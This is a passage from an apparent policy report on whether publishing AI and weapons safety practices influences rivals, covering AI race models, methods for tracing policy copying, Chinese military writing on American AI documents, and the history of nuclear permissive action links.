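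Professional racing is closer to military competition, because drivers can use extra safety to improve their chances of winning. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* describes a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, after it required head-and-neck restraints. Serious driver injuries almost disappeared, but accidents per race rose.

### Safety in a race

Game theorists have built models of technology races in which *s*, the loss of competitive speed, depends on what everyone else does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so the larger µ is, the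 less cutting corners matters compared with capability. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), capped at 1, where *e* is the level of enmity. With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and µ = 1, the safety level is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, the safety level reaches 1 and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

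Armstrong and colleagues did not model published safety research, but under their formula, a new method that halved the capability a team gives up for each unit of safety would have the same effect as doubling µ. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster would fall from 50 percent to zero.

A model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe is less encouraging. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* illustrates it with the example of a safety breakthrough that its discoverers share with every company and government. The breakthrough makes systems safer at the same level of performance, but competitors can now accept the risk of building more powerful ones, and the competition between them can cancel the whole safety gain.

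This result depends on where the competitors start. If they already operate near a performance boundary, where further performance is too expensive, they cannot trade the new safety for more performance, so the breakthrough reduces risk. In some versions of the model a breakthrough raises total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. The model leaves out the possibility that safer technology encourages research that moves the boundary.

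*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models how enmity affects two states that can deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. Small safety improvements can tempt them to deploy more dangerous versions, but beyond some level every further improvement lowers total risk. They reach this level sooner when enmity is high, which is a reason to share safety knowledge with enemies, if they use it. But enmity also makes delay more damaging, so an enemy will reject more of the practices that slow it down.

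The newest models also differ on how much of a safety gain remains after companies respond to it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Each considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates. If safety research became 25 percent more productive for all three and none changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements that Gan tested, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

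Those percentages come from a scenario. Gan took the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the critical period of AI development lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of competition would make them spend half. The companies also cannot change the share they spend on safety, although that would be an obvious response to better safety methods.

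*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continually adjust their speed while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. They risk a shared disaster only while the leading company's capability is above the threshold. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk above the threshold is low. If that risk is high, the companies restrain themselves out of self-interest, and in between either outcome is possible.

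In this model, shared safety knowledge can encourage either restraint or racing. Research that makes the threshold rise faster encourages restraint, because companies that wait for safety to catch up can then advance more quickly. A safeguard that makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold encourages racing. The size of the danger matters here, unlike in the winner-takes-all model, partly because companies earn continuing profits that a disaster would end and there is no final prize.

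### What rivals learn about each other

A published safety practice can also reveal how advanced the publisher is. For example, detailed test results show roughly what a weapon can do. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If everyone knows that two teams are nearly equal in capability, each can win by skipping a few safety precautions.

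*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the highest score always wins, so a state with a small lead may still lose. When luck matters enough, the race is safer if both states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own, because states that discover a wide gap compete less, and this outweighs the danger from close races. When even a small lead is decisive, the race is again more dangerous if both states know each other's capabilities.

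Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American missile buildup after 1957 as an example of dangerous ignorance. The United States wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

They also found that races become more dangerous if leaders care less about disasters, as they expect autocrats to. A democracy racing against an autocracy then lowers its safety in response. These results assume that safety reduces performance in direct proportion and that everyone knows how well safety measures work. The model also treats what states know as fixed, so it cannot show whether they would choose to publish. Fudenberg and Koh give a separate argument for openness. If companies can hide their progress for a while, a company gains more by cheating on mutual restraint, because it can build a larger lead before the other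 responds.

People playing a simplified race also react to their position in it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experimental game in which a safe move advances a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The leader at the end wins a prize, but each unsafe move raises the player's own risk of losing everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often, and that players also responded to their opponent's last move. This suggests that *s* matters more to a rival that thinks it is losing, and that the rival will watch what the publisher does as well as what it publishes. But the players risked only their own winnings, so the game cannot show how people treat harm to others.

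Publishing also gives up the chance to ask for something in return. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard stops pursuing one dangerous technology. Cash payments often fail in this model because a leader that gets far enough ahead has no reason to keep paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. This is a reason to bargain over knowledge that a rival wants for its own purposes. It is a weaker reason to withhold a pure safeguard, because the leader may want the rival to use the safeguard more than the rival does.

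## How to tell copying from coincidence

Rivals can develop similar rules independently, so a researcher who suspects copying has to trace the practice from the published text to the rival's operations and check at each step what else could explain the evidence. The same test works for coded locks on nuclear weapons, rules on disclosing software vulnerabilities, and requirements for human judgment.

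### The chain of evidence

Publishing a safety practice can make a rival's weapons safer only if someone on the rival's side notices the text, officials discuss it, and the rival adopts the practice, usually writing it into policy before putting it into use.

| Link | Evidence for it | What secrecy hides |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A dated public text with enough detail to copy | Briefings or leaks that reached the rival earlier |
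| Notice by the rival | Translations, citations, conference papers, questions raised in talks | Intelligence reports and classified translations |
| Internal discussion | Minutes, draft rules, memoirs, interviews with officials | Nearly everything, often for decades |
| Adoption on paper | A regulation, manual or official statement | Classified orders that the rival never announces |
| Adoption in practice | Test records, exercises, changed equipment, accident reports | Whether anyone follows the rule, and most changes to software |

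Evidence that a rival noticed a practice is fairly easy to find, because many military journals are public, but it is weak evidence of copying. Starke (2013), in *Qualitative methods for the study of policy diffusion*, describes Kurt Weyland's research on how Chile's private pension system spread through Latin America. Officials in Brazil and Costa Rica studied the Chilean reform, but their governments chose less radical alternatives. In Bolivia, the finance ministry's budget director heard the reform's architect speak at a business conference, talked with him over lunch, and later described the meeting as a turning point. Bolivia then copied the Chilean model with extensive advice from Chilean experts. Weyland could establish this because officials agreed to interviews, but researchers can rarely interview the people who write Chinese or Russian weapons rules.

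Secrecy also makes missing evidence hard to interpret. If there is no public trace of a Chinese debate about an American rule, there may have been no debate, or the records may be classified. Outsiders can see equipment more easily than how people use it, and having the equipment doesn't prove that a country has adopted the practice. Horowitz found that the Soviet Union built aircraft carriers but never managed to adopt carrier warfare, which also required supporting ships and an organization able to run large carrier operations.

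### What else could explain a similar rule

The simplest alternative to copying is independent invention. In *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, Braun and Gilardi (2006) use the term "spurious diffusion" for a pattern that looks like copying but arises because governments react separately to similar pressures. They point out that this explanation assumes the problem has an inherently rational solution, since otherwise many governments would be unlikely to reach the same answer on their own.

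Matching arbitrary details suggest copying. Two armed forces might independently decide that a senior officer must approve plans written with a language model. They are much less likely to independently choose the rank of lieutenant colonel and a log with the same three entries. If the rival has drafts of the rule from before the American publication, it probably invented the rule itself.

Adoption dates alone cannot show whether one rival copied another. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, compared a model in which governments learn from one another's experiments with one in which each learns only from its own. The results were so similar that much of what scholars had accepted as evidence of diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

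A shared shock, such as a fatal drone accident, could also lead several governments to tighten their testing within a year. In that case, the rival's rule would probably address the cause of the accident, and governments that never saw the American text would probably act too. Copying is more likely if the rival's rule also includes American provisions unrelated to the accident.

Both governments may instead have used a third source, such as a UN resolution. If the rival's wording follows the UN text in passages where the UN and American texts differ, the UN is the more likely source. American influence would still be possible, since American diplomats may have helped write the UN text.

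Domestic politics can produce the same rule for unrelated reasons. A leader who distrusts the generals may demand central approval of every autonomous weapon. In that case, the rule should follow a domestic event, such as a purge, and probably cover matters that the American rule does not. But an official might also use an American text to win an argument that began at home. If early drafts survive, they could show whether the proposal changed after the American text appeared.

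Direct assistance usually involves visits, contracts, training or shipments of equipment. The best sign of it is a technical detail that the publishing state never made public, though espionage could also explain such a detail. Using a stolen safeguard counts as emulation, but it is not evidence in favor of publication.

In a negotiated exchange, both sides take on obligations, often on the same date, and one side may stop complying if the other withdraws. A rule that a rival adopted without a bargain is more likely to survive the collapse of talks. Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, use "diffusion" only for uncoordinated processes, which excludes such bargains.

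The same rule can have more than one explanation. According to Braun and Gilardi, researchers commonly find that domestic causes and diffusion both matter. The practical question is often how much difference publication made, for example whether the rival acted sooner or wrote a stricter rule than it otherwise would have.

### Process tracing and the comparison with allies

Process tracing means reconstructing, step by step, how officials reached a decision and checking whether each competing explanation fits the evidence. One kind of check is a "hoop" test, which an explanation must pass to remain plausible. For example, if a rival copied a published rule, its officials must have had access to the text before they wrote their own. Failing this test seriously weakens the copying explanation, but passing it does little to support it, since anyone with an internet connection can read a public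 directive.

Passing a "smoking gun" test strongly supports an explanation, while failing one weakens it without eliminating it, according to BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods. Copied mistakes are this kind of evidence. *Dysfunctional Policy Transfer in National Tax Blacklists* (Sharman, 2010) found that governments compiling lists of foreign tax havens had cut and pasted from other countries' lists, including the errors. A Chinese rule that used the Pentagon directive's ambiguous phrase "specific target group" without clarifying it would be similar evidence.

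Researchers will often find no conclusive evidence of copying even where it took place, because officials may disguise what they borrow from a rival. Starke notes that some also hide foreign influence to keep the credit for a reform.

Process tracing is better at showing that copying happened than at showing why. Lee and Strang made this point about Australia's borrowing from British public-sector reforms. Australia might have looked to Britain because of colonial history, trade or economic competition, and we could not tell which from knowing more about the British program. Similarly, minutes might show that Russian officers read an American testing manual, but not whether they wanted more reliable weapons or a better reputation.

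Comparing rivals with allies can help distinguish copying from coincidence. If allies adopt a practice and rivals do not, the published text was probably usable, and the rivals lacked a motive, the ability to adopt it, or trust in the source. If both groups adopt it at about the same time, a common cause is more likely, such as an accident or a new technology. If allies had already adopted it before the United States published anything, publication cannot explain their decision and may not explain the rivals' decision either.

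Comparing rivals with allies has limits, because allies often receive direct help as well as the published text. Starke also warns that comparing a few countries cannot show that copying occurred, since they differ in too many other ways. Countries that are neither allies nor rivals would be a useful third group.

### Measuring shared text

Researchers can also use software to search for copied passages. In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) did this with 36 documents, totaling 1,539 pages, that education departments in 35 American states and Puerto Rico had issued to guide schools on AI. They counted the exact sequences of 5, 8 and 10 words that documents shared. They also used Sentence-BERT, a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Separately, one author read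 every passage that cited another state's work.

The documents shared 6,239 ten-word phrases and 88 nearly identical sentences. The phrase count can overstate the amount of copying because the phrases overlap, and a single copied sentence of 30 words contains 21 of them. The researchers found 61 citations of other states, but only eight acknowledged taking something specific, as when Wisconsin presented material "borrowed from" Washington.

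Some of the shared wording came from a guidance template published by TeachAI, an initiative that the nonprofit Code.org helped launch. Wyoming used the template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. A researcher who compared only Utah's and West Virginia's documents could easily conclude that one had copied the other. The method cannot show which state influenced another, and Memon and colleagues used only the latest version of each document, so they could not tell which state first used a phrase.

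Publishing early did not guarantee attention. Oregon was the first state to issue guidance, and California followed a month later, in September 2023, but only four states cite California's. Influence is also easy to detect among American education departments, because they write in the same language and have little reason to hide what they borrow.

Stock phrases are a common source of false matches. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* analyzed more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025 and found that copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions. Repetition within a state was common, evidently because legislators reuse their own standard wording. According to *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), governments' public registers of AI systems may resemble one another because of similar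 administrative problems, widely shared norms or a limited vocabulary for describing AI.

AI writing tools could become another source of shared phrases. Eleven of the 36 school documents include a disclosure that their writers used AI. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looked for signs of AI-written text in American and Chinese government documents, although detectors can miss text that has been paraphrased. If officials in both countries draft with similar models, their rules may share wording that neither country copied from the other.

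Translation can hide copying or create the appearance of it. A Chinese translation of an American rule shares no ten-word English phrase with the original. If a researcher uses software to translate a Chinese document into English, the software might turn a word for "controllable" into "governable", the Pentagon's term, and produce a match that the Chinese author never intended. It might also replace a borrowed phrase with a synonym and hide a real match.

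Software that compares meanings across languages avoids some of this, but its scores are hard to interpret. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), most similarity scores for AI policy texts fell between 40 and 65, where 100 is a perfect match, partly because such software can produce scores within a narrow range. Even a high score would not show causation. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics* (2026), which compared the European Union's AI Act with theories of ethics, does not claim that similarity establishes a causal or directional relationship.

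To reduce false matches, a researcher can remove phrases that also appear in UN texts or in the rival's own earlier rules, and then ask bilingual readers to check what remains.

### An illustrative Bayesian calculation

A researcher can use Bayes' rule to combine clues that are each inconclusive. Suppose, for illustration, that before looking at the clues, the researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Chinese officials copied a testing rule from an American one. The odds of copying are then 20 to 80, or 0.25. Each clue multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the clue is if the officials copied the rule than if they did not.

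The Chinese rule appeared soon after the American one, which has a ratio of 2. A Chinese drafting note cites the American rule, which has a ratio of 5. Both rules also resemble an earlier UN text, which makes copying less likely and has a ratio of 0.5. The new odds are

0.25 × 2 × 5 × 0.5 = 1.25

and the probability of copying is 1.25 / 2.25, or about 56 percent.

This multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent. That is, if we already knew whether the officials copied, learning one clue would not change how likely the others are. The next table shows what happens when the clues are not independent.

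| How the clues are related | Timing | Citation | UN text | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 56% |
| The UN text prompted both rules, which explains the timing | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 38% |
| As above, and the Chinese note probably took its citation from the UN text's footnotes | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 16% |
| The Chinese note cites a clause that only the American rule contains, so the shared UN text no longer counts against copying | 2 | 5 | 1 | 71% |

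The same three clues can therefore leave the researcher either less confident than at the start or much more confident. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, caution that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously, but think the exercise can show exactly where scholars disagree. For example, two scholars who disagree only about where the citation came from would know to compare the Chinese note with the UN footnotes.

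The same arithmetic shows that a missing citation is weak evidence against copying. If 25 percent of officials who copy a rule cite it, and 5 percent of those who do not copy it also cite it, a citation has a ratio of 5 and a missing citation has a ratio of 75/95, or about 0.79. With the original ratios for timing and the UN text, a missing citation would lower the probability of copying only from 20 to 16 percent.

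All these probabilities are about whether the rival copied the written rule. If half of all copied rules led to changes in testing, a 56 percent chance of copying would mean only a 28 percent chance that the rival had copied the rule and changed how it tests its weapons.

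## What Chinese military writers take from American documents

Chinese officers and defense engineers follow American work on military AI closely, and many write openly about the need to catch up. Evidence that they have adopted American safety practices is much harder to find. Much of what outsiders know about their thinking comes from Chinese journals. An earlier CSET study was based on 58 journal articles from 2016–2020 because high-level plans are "poor indicators of AI development in practice", whereas the people who write the articles work on the technology day to day.

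### How often Chinese authors mention the United States

For *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), Zeng searched China's largest academic database, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. The search found 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totaling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Officers, defense engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote most of them. Zeng reviewed every article and used software to count words.

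Ninety of the articles (64 percent) mentioned the United States. The articles named it more often than all other countries combined, including Russia, Japan, Britain and Israel. This is good evidence that Chinese military writers notice what the United States does. Their most common phrases include "the US publishes" and "the US proposes", so they evidently follow its publications too.

The counts are less informative about what these writers want to learn. None of the common phrases that Zeng lists concerns testing, safety or human control, though a list of neighboring words is a poor way to find such subjects. A sentence that Zeng considers typical is more informative. It lists an American defense strategy, a federal AI research plan, a roadmap for unmanned systems and new concepts such as drone swarms, all as steps toward weapons like intelligent missiles. It does not mention the research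 plan's chapter on safety, and it attributes the plan to the US military, although a civilian White House council published it.

Chinese authors may also mention the United States to criticize it. Ding and Jiang (2025), two Shanghai academics, argue in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* that Washington is letting AI spread from conventional weapons into nuclear ones to preserve its dominance. They want China to strengthen its own AI forces and to promote global rules for military AI. A Chinese expert can therefore favor safety rules out of fear of American weapons, without admiring American rules.

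Zeng's sample has other limits. It contains no internal documents. Searching titles for "military" misses articles that use "weapon" or "equipment" instead, as an engineer's paper on testing drones might. A few long articles about American programs could account for many of the mentions. Because the sample ends in 2022, it doesn't cover Chinese authors' reactions to the Political Declaration or the updated Pentagon directive, both from 2023.

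Zeng nevertheless concludes that American norms, including those on human control of nuclear weapons and on autonomous weapons, "have affected China's position for better or worse". The word counts cannot support this. To test it, a researcher would have to record which articles cite an American safety rule, whether they cite it approvingly, and whether Chinese policy changed afterward. Zeng also makes the more modest and reasonable suggestion that Chinese interest in American ideas gives Washington a chance to promote safe practices, but warns that if a country seems to succeed by cutting short its weapons tests, others will feel pressure to do the same.

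### The Third Offset Strategy and AlphaGo

The first article in Zeng's sample dates from 1988. Its author, Qian Xiaojiang, described American progress on AI systems that help commanders make decisions and urged China to have "some sense of urgency". Chinese defense writers then showed little interest in the subject until 2015.

In late 2014 the US defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, introduced the Third Offset Strategy, an effort to preserve America's military lead through new technology. Many Chinese strategists saw it as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the United States was trying to widen the gap and that China "urgently needs to catch up".

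In early 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. The most cited and most downloaded article in Zeng's sample explains how AlphaGo works and how armed forces could use the technology. One of its authors, Hu Xiaofeng of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) National Defence University, wrote elsewhere that an army could catch up in mechanization by buying new equipment, but that one that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because "war may not give you time".

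Waltz's theory predicts this reaction, since frightened strategists wanted to match their rival's strength. The Third Offset is a fairly good example of a published American strategy that Chinese writers wanted to emulate for the military capability it offered. The effect of publication itself is less certain. AlphaGo, a shock to both sides, would probably have interested Chinese officers in AI even if Hagel had never given a speech, and Zeng's annual counts cannot separate the two effects.

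Some Chinese authors did not share the enthusiasm. In 2022 Li Hao and Du Yanbo cautioned the PLA against adopting AI hastily with only a vague understanding of its prospects. They thought doing so could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Zeng found such caution rare in the sample.

### China's 2017 plan and the American reports

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (Allen and Kania, 2017) argued that it closely resembled three reports the Obama administration had published in late 2016. Both governments wanted long-term research funding, cooperation with private companies, more AI specialists, and investment to reduce AI's risks. Allen and Kania wrote that a reader could be forgiven for thinking the Chinese drafters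 had the White House reports "on their desks".

Their case depends on the similarity of the texts and the order in which they appeared, with no drafts or interviews to support it. The Chinese drafters did know that other governments had published AI plans. They wrote that developed countries were "intensifying the introduction of plans and strategies" for AI, but did not name any.

China had also started planning before the American reports came out. The Wilson Center (2017) describes a robotics plan from April 2016 and a three-year AI plan. CSET's translation of the AI plan, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, is based on a text that the Chinese government posted that May. *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, places the 2017 plan in China's own tradition of central planning. China therefore did not need to get the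 idea of a national AI plan from the United States, but its drafters could still have borrowed particular passages.

Two of the American reports appeared in October 2016: the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and a companion research plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The table compares them with the Chinese text translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

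| Subject | American reports | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Long-term investment, especially in basic research | Long-term support for basic theory and large national projects |
| Test data | Shared public datasets and test environments | Public data libraries and standard test datasets |
| Machine ethics | Systems that handle ethical issues at "multiple levels of judgment" | An ethical and moral "multi-level judgment structure" |
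| Evaluation | Research on explaining AI decisions, checking systems and resisting attacks | Test platforms, security certification, and assessment of risk and interpretability |
| Self-modifying AI | Research on confining it and on keeping it to its designers' goals | No direct counterpart, only a call to study "robot alienation" |
| Education | Ethics, security and safety in AI courses | Courses combining AI with law, psychology and other fields, but no mention of ethics or safety |
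| Autonomous weapons | Senior approval before development and again before fielding, rigorous testing, and training | No counterpart |

The closest match on a safety subject is in machine ethics. The American research plan predicts that AI systems will use several levels of ethical judgment, from quick rules to slower reasoning. The Chinese drafters included a similar idea in half a sentence, without explaining the levels. The phrase is unusual enough to suggest borrowing, but the idea in the American plan came from a 2016 workshop paper on robot ethics, which the Chinese drafters could have read themselves. If they did copy the American text, they copied a research goal rather than a working safeguard.

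The plans have less in common on evaluation than they appear to in the table. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the Chinese section on evaluation begins with national security and the protection of secrets. It then makes employment the near-term priority. Job losses are also the main risk Allen and Kania discuss. They point out that unemployment could threaten the Communist Party's survival, so Chinese leaders had their own reasons to worry about it. The Chinese plan is more demanding than the American reports in one respect, because it calls for government supervision of AI from algorithm design to use, while *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* recommends first checking whether existing regulations are adequate.

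*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and this is the passage most relevant to a military rival. If the Chinese drafters had the report, they had this summary too. Yet the Chinese plan's section on military AI, which covers command, war-gaming and equipment, has no rule on human judgment or weapons testing. The phrase "human in the loop" appears elsewhere in the plan, but as a topic for research on cooperation between people and machines. Software that looked for shared phrases would therefore find a match, even though the two governments share no rule.

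This omission is only weak evidence that China rejected the American rules. The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, so a State Council plan is an unlikely place for weapons rules. The PLA may also keep its own rules secret. But the comparison shows that a rival can borrow heavily from a government's plans for building AI while taking little from its plans for making AI safe.

### What Chinese authors write about AI risk

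Chinese defense experts worry about the safety of military AI. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020–2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing and using military AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and people in the defense industry wrote 16.

Many of the writers worried that nobody can explain how AI systems reach their conclusions, which they thought would be especially dangerous in nuclear command or early warning. Some pointed out that an enemy can fool a neural network with specially designed inputs. Others feared that people might lose control of AI systems, or that unreliable weapons might attack civilians or friendly troops or even start a war between great powers.

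The Chinese writers also criticized their country's testing. Some argued that no one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation, that the tests can themselves be dangerous, and that China lacks standards for them. They proposed standard datasets for evaluating AI-enabled missiles, special test sites for unmanned equipment, and rigorous tests of each component before engineers link them into a larger system. Bresnick treats such recommendations as evidence of present weaknesses, because openly criticizing the PLA can damage an author's career.

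These concerns are similar to the Pentagon's, but Bresnick does not report whether the Chinese writers cite the Pentagon's directive or any other American safety rule. The resemblance could instead come from civilian AI research, which engineers in both countries read and which commonly uses terms such as "explainability" and "robustness". Bresnick also sorted the Chinese concerns under headings like these, which may make them look more American than they are.

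Other concerns come from China's own circumstances, and Chinese writers could have identified them without reading American documents. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so its engineers have little combat data for training AI, and some authors doubted that exercises were intense enough to make up for this. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still keeps some of its data on paper.

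Bresnick gives two examples of Chinese authors drawing on American experience, both about problems the US military had. One article discusses a 2011 cyberattack on drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to show that even the most advanced armed forces are vulnerable. Other authors noted that the US military had postponed expanding its unmanned forces because its systems did not work well together. Two examples are weak evidence, but they fit the expectation that rivals learn more from each other's visible failures than from their rules.

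The writers Bresnick studied sound much more cautious than those Zeng studied, probably largely because the two researchers chose their articles differently. Bresnick's search terms included "nuclear weapons", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", and the 59 articles are those that discussed problems. We cannot tell from either study what proportion of Chinese officers worry about AI safety. Bresnick also does not claim that these writers influence the PLA, so an article that calls for better testing does not show that testing has improved.

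More recent research has not settled where these concerns come from. RAND (2026) analyzed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025, but its purpose was to assess the direction, scope and challenges of the PLA's AI modernization. A more direct test would compare how often the articles' footnotes cite American safety rules with how often they cite American weapons programs. Frequent citations of the rules would show that the writers had noticed them, but a lack of citations would not prove that they hadn't.

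These findings may not hold for Russia. Zeng and Bresnick studied articles in Chinese, and in Zeng's sample Russia is one of the countries that Chinese authors watch. A comparable study would have to search Russian military journals separately for American safety rules and American weapons programs, because many references to the United States could again reflect interest in weapons alone.

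## Nuclear safeguards: what disclosure achieved and where it fell short

People who want to share safeguards with rivals usually cite the PAL, the coded lock on nuclear weapons. NSCAI dated the American sharing to the 1970s, but historians usually discuss disclosures from 1961 to 1963, which conveyed the idea of a lock rather than the lock itself. The PAL is therefore a better test of publication than the commission's account implies. But the result is hard to interpret because outsiders still do not know exactly when Soviet weapons got locks, or why.

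### How the safeguards work

The first PALs were little more than combination locks that engineers could add to existing weapons. The crew guarding a weapon did not know the combination, and neither would a thief or rogue officer who got hold of it. If the president authorized an attack, higher command would send the combination, and the crew would enter it before arming the weapon.

Later PALs do the same job with electronics inside the weapon, use longer codes and shut down after a few wrong entries. Different codes can release different groups of weapons, so leaders can unlock some without unlocking all. Modern locks also depend on an organization that creates, stores and changes the codes. According to Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete*, the American code management system took several years to modernize and has equipment at headquarters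 and field bases.

The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule is easier to explain than to follow. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons, describes the background checks, medical evaluations and interviews that people must pass before they can be one of the two.

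Neither a PAL nor a second person can stop lightning or a fire from setting off a weapon, so American designers put the parts that trigger the explosion behind a barrier that blocks stray electricity. A switch called a stronglink lets current through only after it receives a distinctive pattern of pulses, which lightning is extremely unlikely to produce. A weaklink, placed close to the stronglink, is a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails in a fire before the stronglink can. The Department of Defense requires that a credible accident have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion.

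These features reduce a weapon's performance. Insensitive high explosive, for example, is much less likely to go off in a crash, but it is heavier and bulkier than ordinary explosive, so some warheads cannot use it. The features also have to suit the particular warhead. An engineer can suggest a combination lock to another country without knowing anything about its weapon, but needs to know a good deal about the weapon to advise on where to put a stronglink.

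### What the United States disclosed

American officials first wanted PALs because of their allies, not the Soviet Union. In several NATO countries, American warheads were mounted on the host country's aircraft or missiles. President Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons in NATO in June 1962, but the American warheads on Turkey's Jupiter missiles still had none during the Cuban missile crisis that October. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. The White House gave the PAL project the highest national priority in March 1963, and in August it took up locks for the Minuteman missiles based in the United States.

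The disclosures began before most of this. The *Saturday Evening Post*, a magazine with millions of American readers, covered the subject in 1961. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the locks in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan. In 1963 Americans raised the subject with Soviet contacts in Chicago and through Pugwash, an international network of scientists and public figures that meets informally to reduce the risk of war. The United States also reportedly used a film to explain the two-person rule to the Soviets.

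Only the article and the speech were publications in the strict sense. Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting could ask questions, which readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* could not, and a film can show how two people check each other's work. But all four ways of spreading the idea were inexpensive, and none required either country to reveal how its warheads worked.

The United States was also publicizing a safeguard it had barely begun to install. A Soviet official who heard about PALs in 1962 learned that the Americans thought the idea worth pursuing, but could not have learned much about how well it worked. Even after installation, the lock's effectiveness depended on how people used it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later said that the unlocking code in the silos had been eight zeros, though the US Air Force has denied this.

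### Whether the Soviet Union copied the lock

Some Soviet citizens certainly heard about PALs, because Americans told them. But the scientists who attended Pugwash meetings were not the engineers who designed missile controls, and no known Soviet minutes or drafts show the idea passing from one group to the other. The case for copying therefore rests mostly on what the Soviet Union did afterward.

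Many Western analysts came to believe that Soviet nuclear weapons had locks by the end of the 1960s. Their evidence includes a later article by Vladimir Tolubko, who commanded the Soviet land-based missile forces from 1972 to 1985. Tolubko was in a position to know what safeguards his missiles had, but he also had an obvious reason to reassure readers that the missiles were under control. His later description also cannot show when the locks were introduced or where the idea came from.

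The Western belief is not strong evidence either. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1995 study in which the contractor BDM compared American assessments of Soviet strategy with its own interviews of former Soviet officials. BDM concluded that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and misunderstood how Moscow made decisions about weapons. Analysts who were wrong about these larger matters could also have been wrong about when engineers fitted a device inside a warhead.

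Pavel Podvig's chronology makes an early date less likely. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that when the Soviet military first took charge of nuclear weapons in the late 1950s, the weapons had no blocking devices similar to PALs, and that these came "much later". That could still mean 1969. But he also writes that Soviet leaders paid little attention to command and control during most of the 1960s, and that the first serious study of nuclear strategy came only in the second half of the decade. If the designers started then, they would have had to work quickly to finish by 1970.

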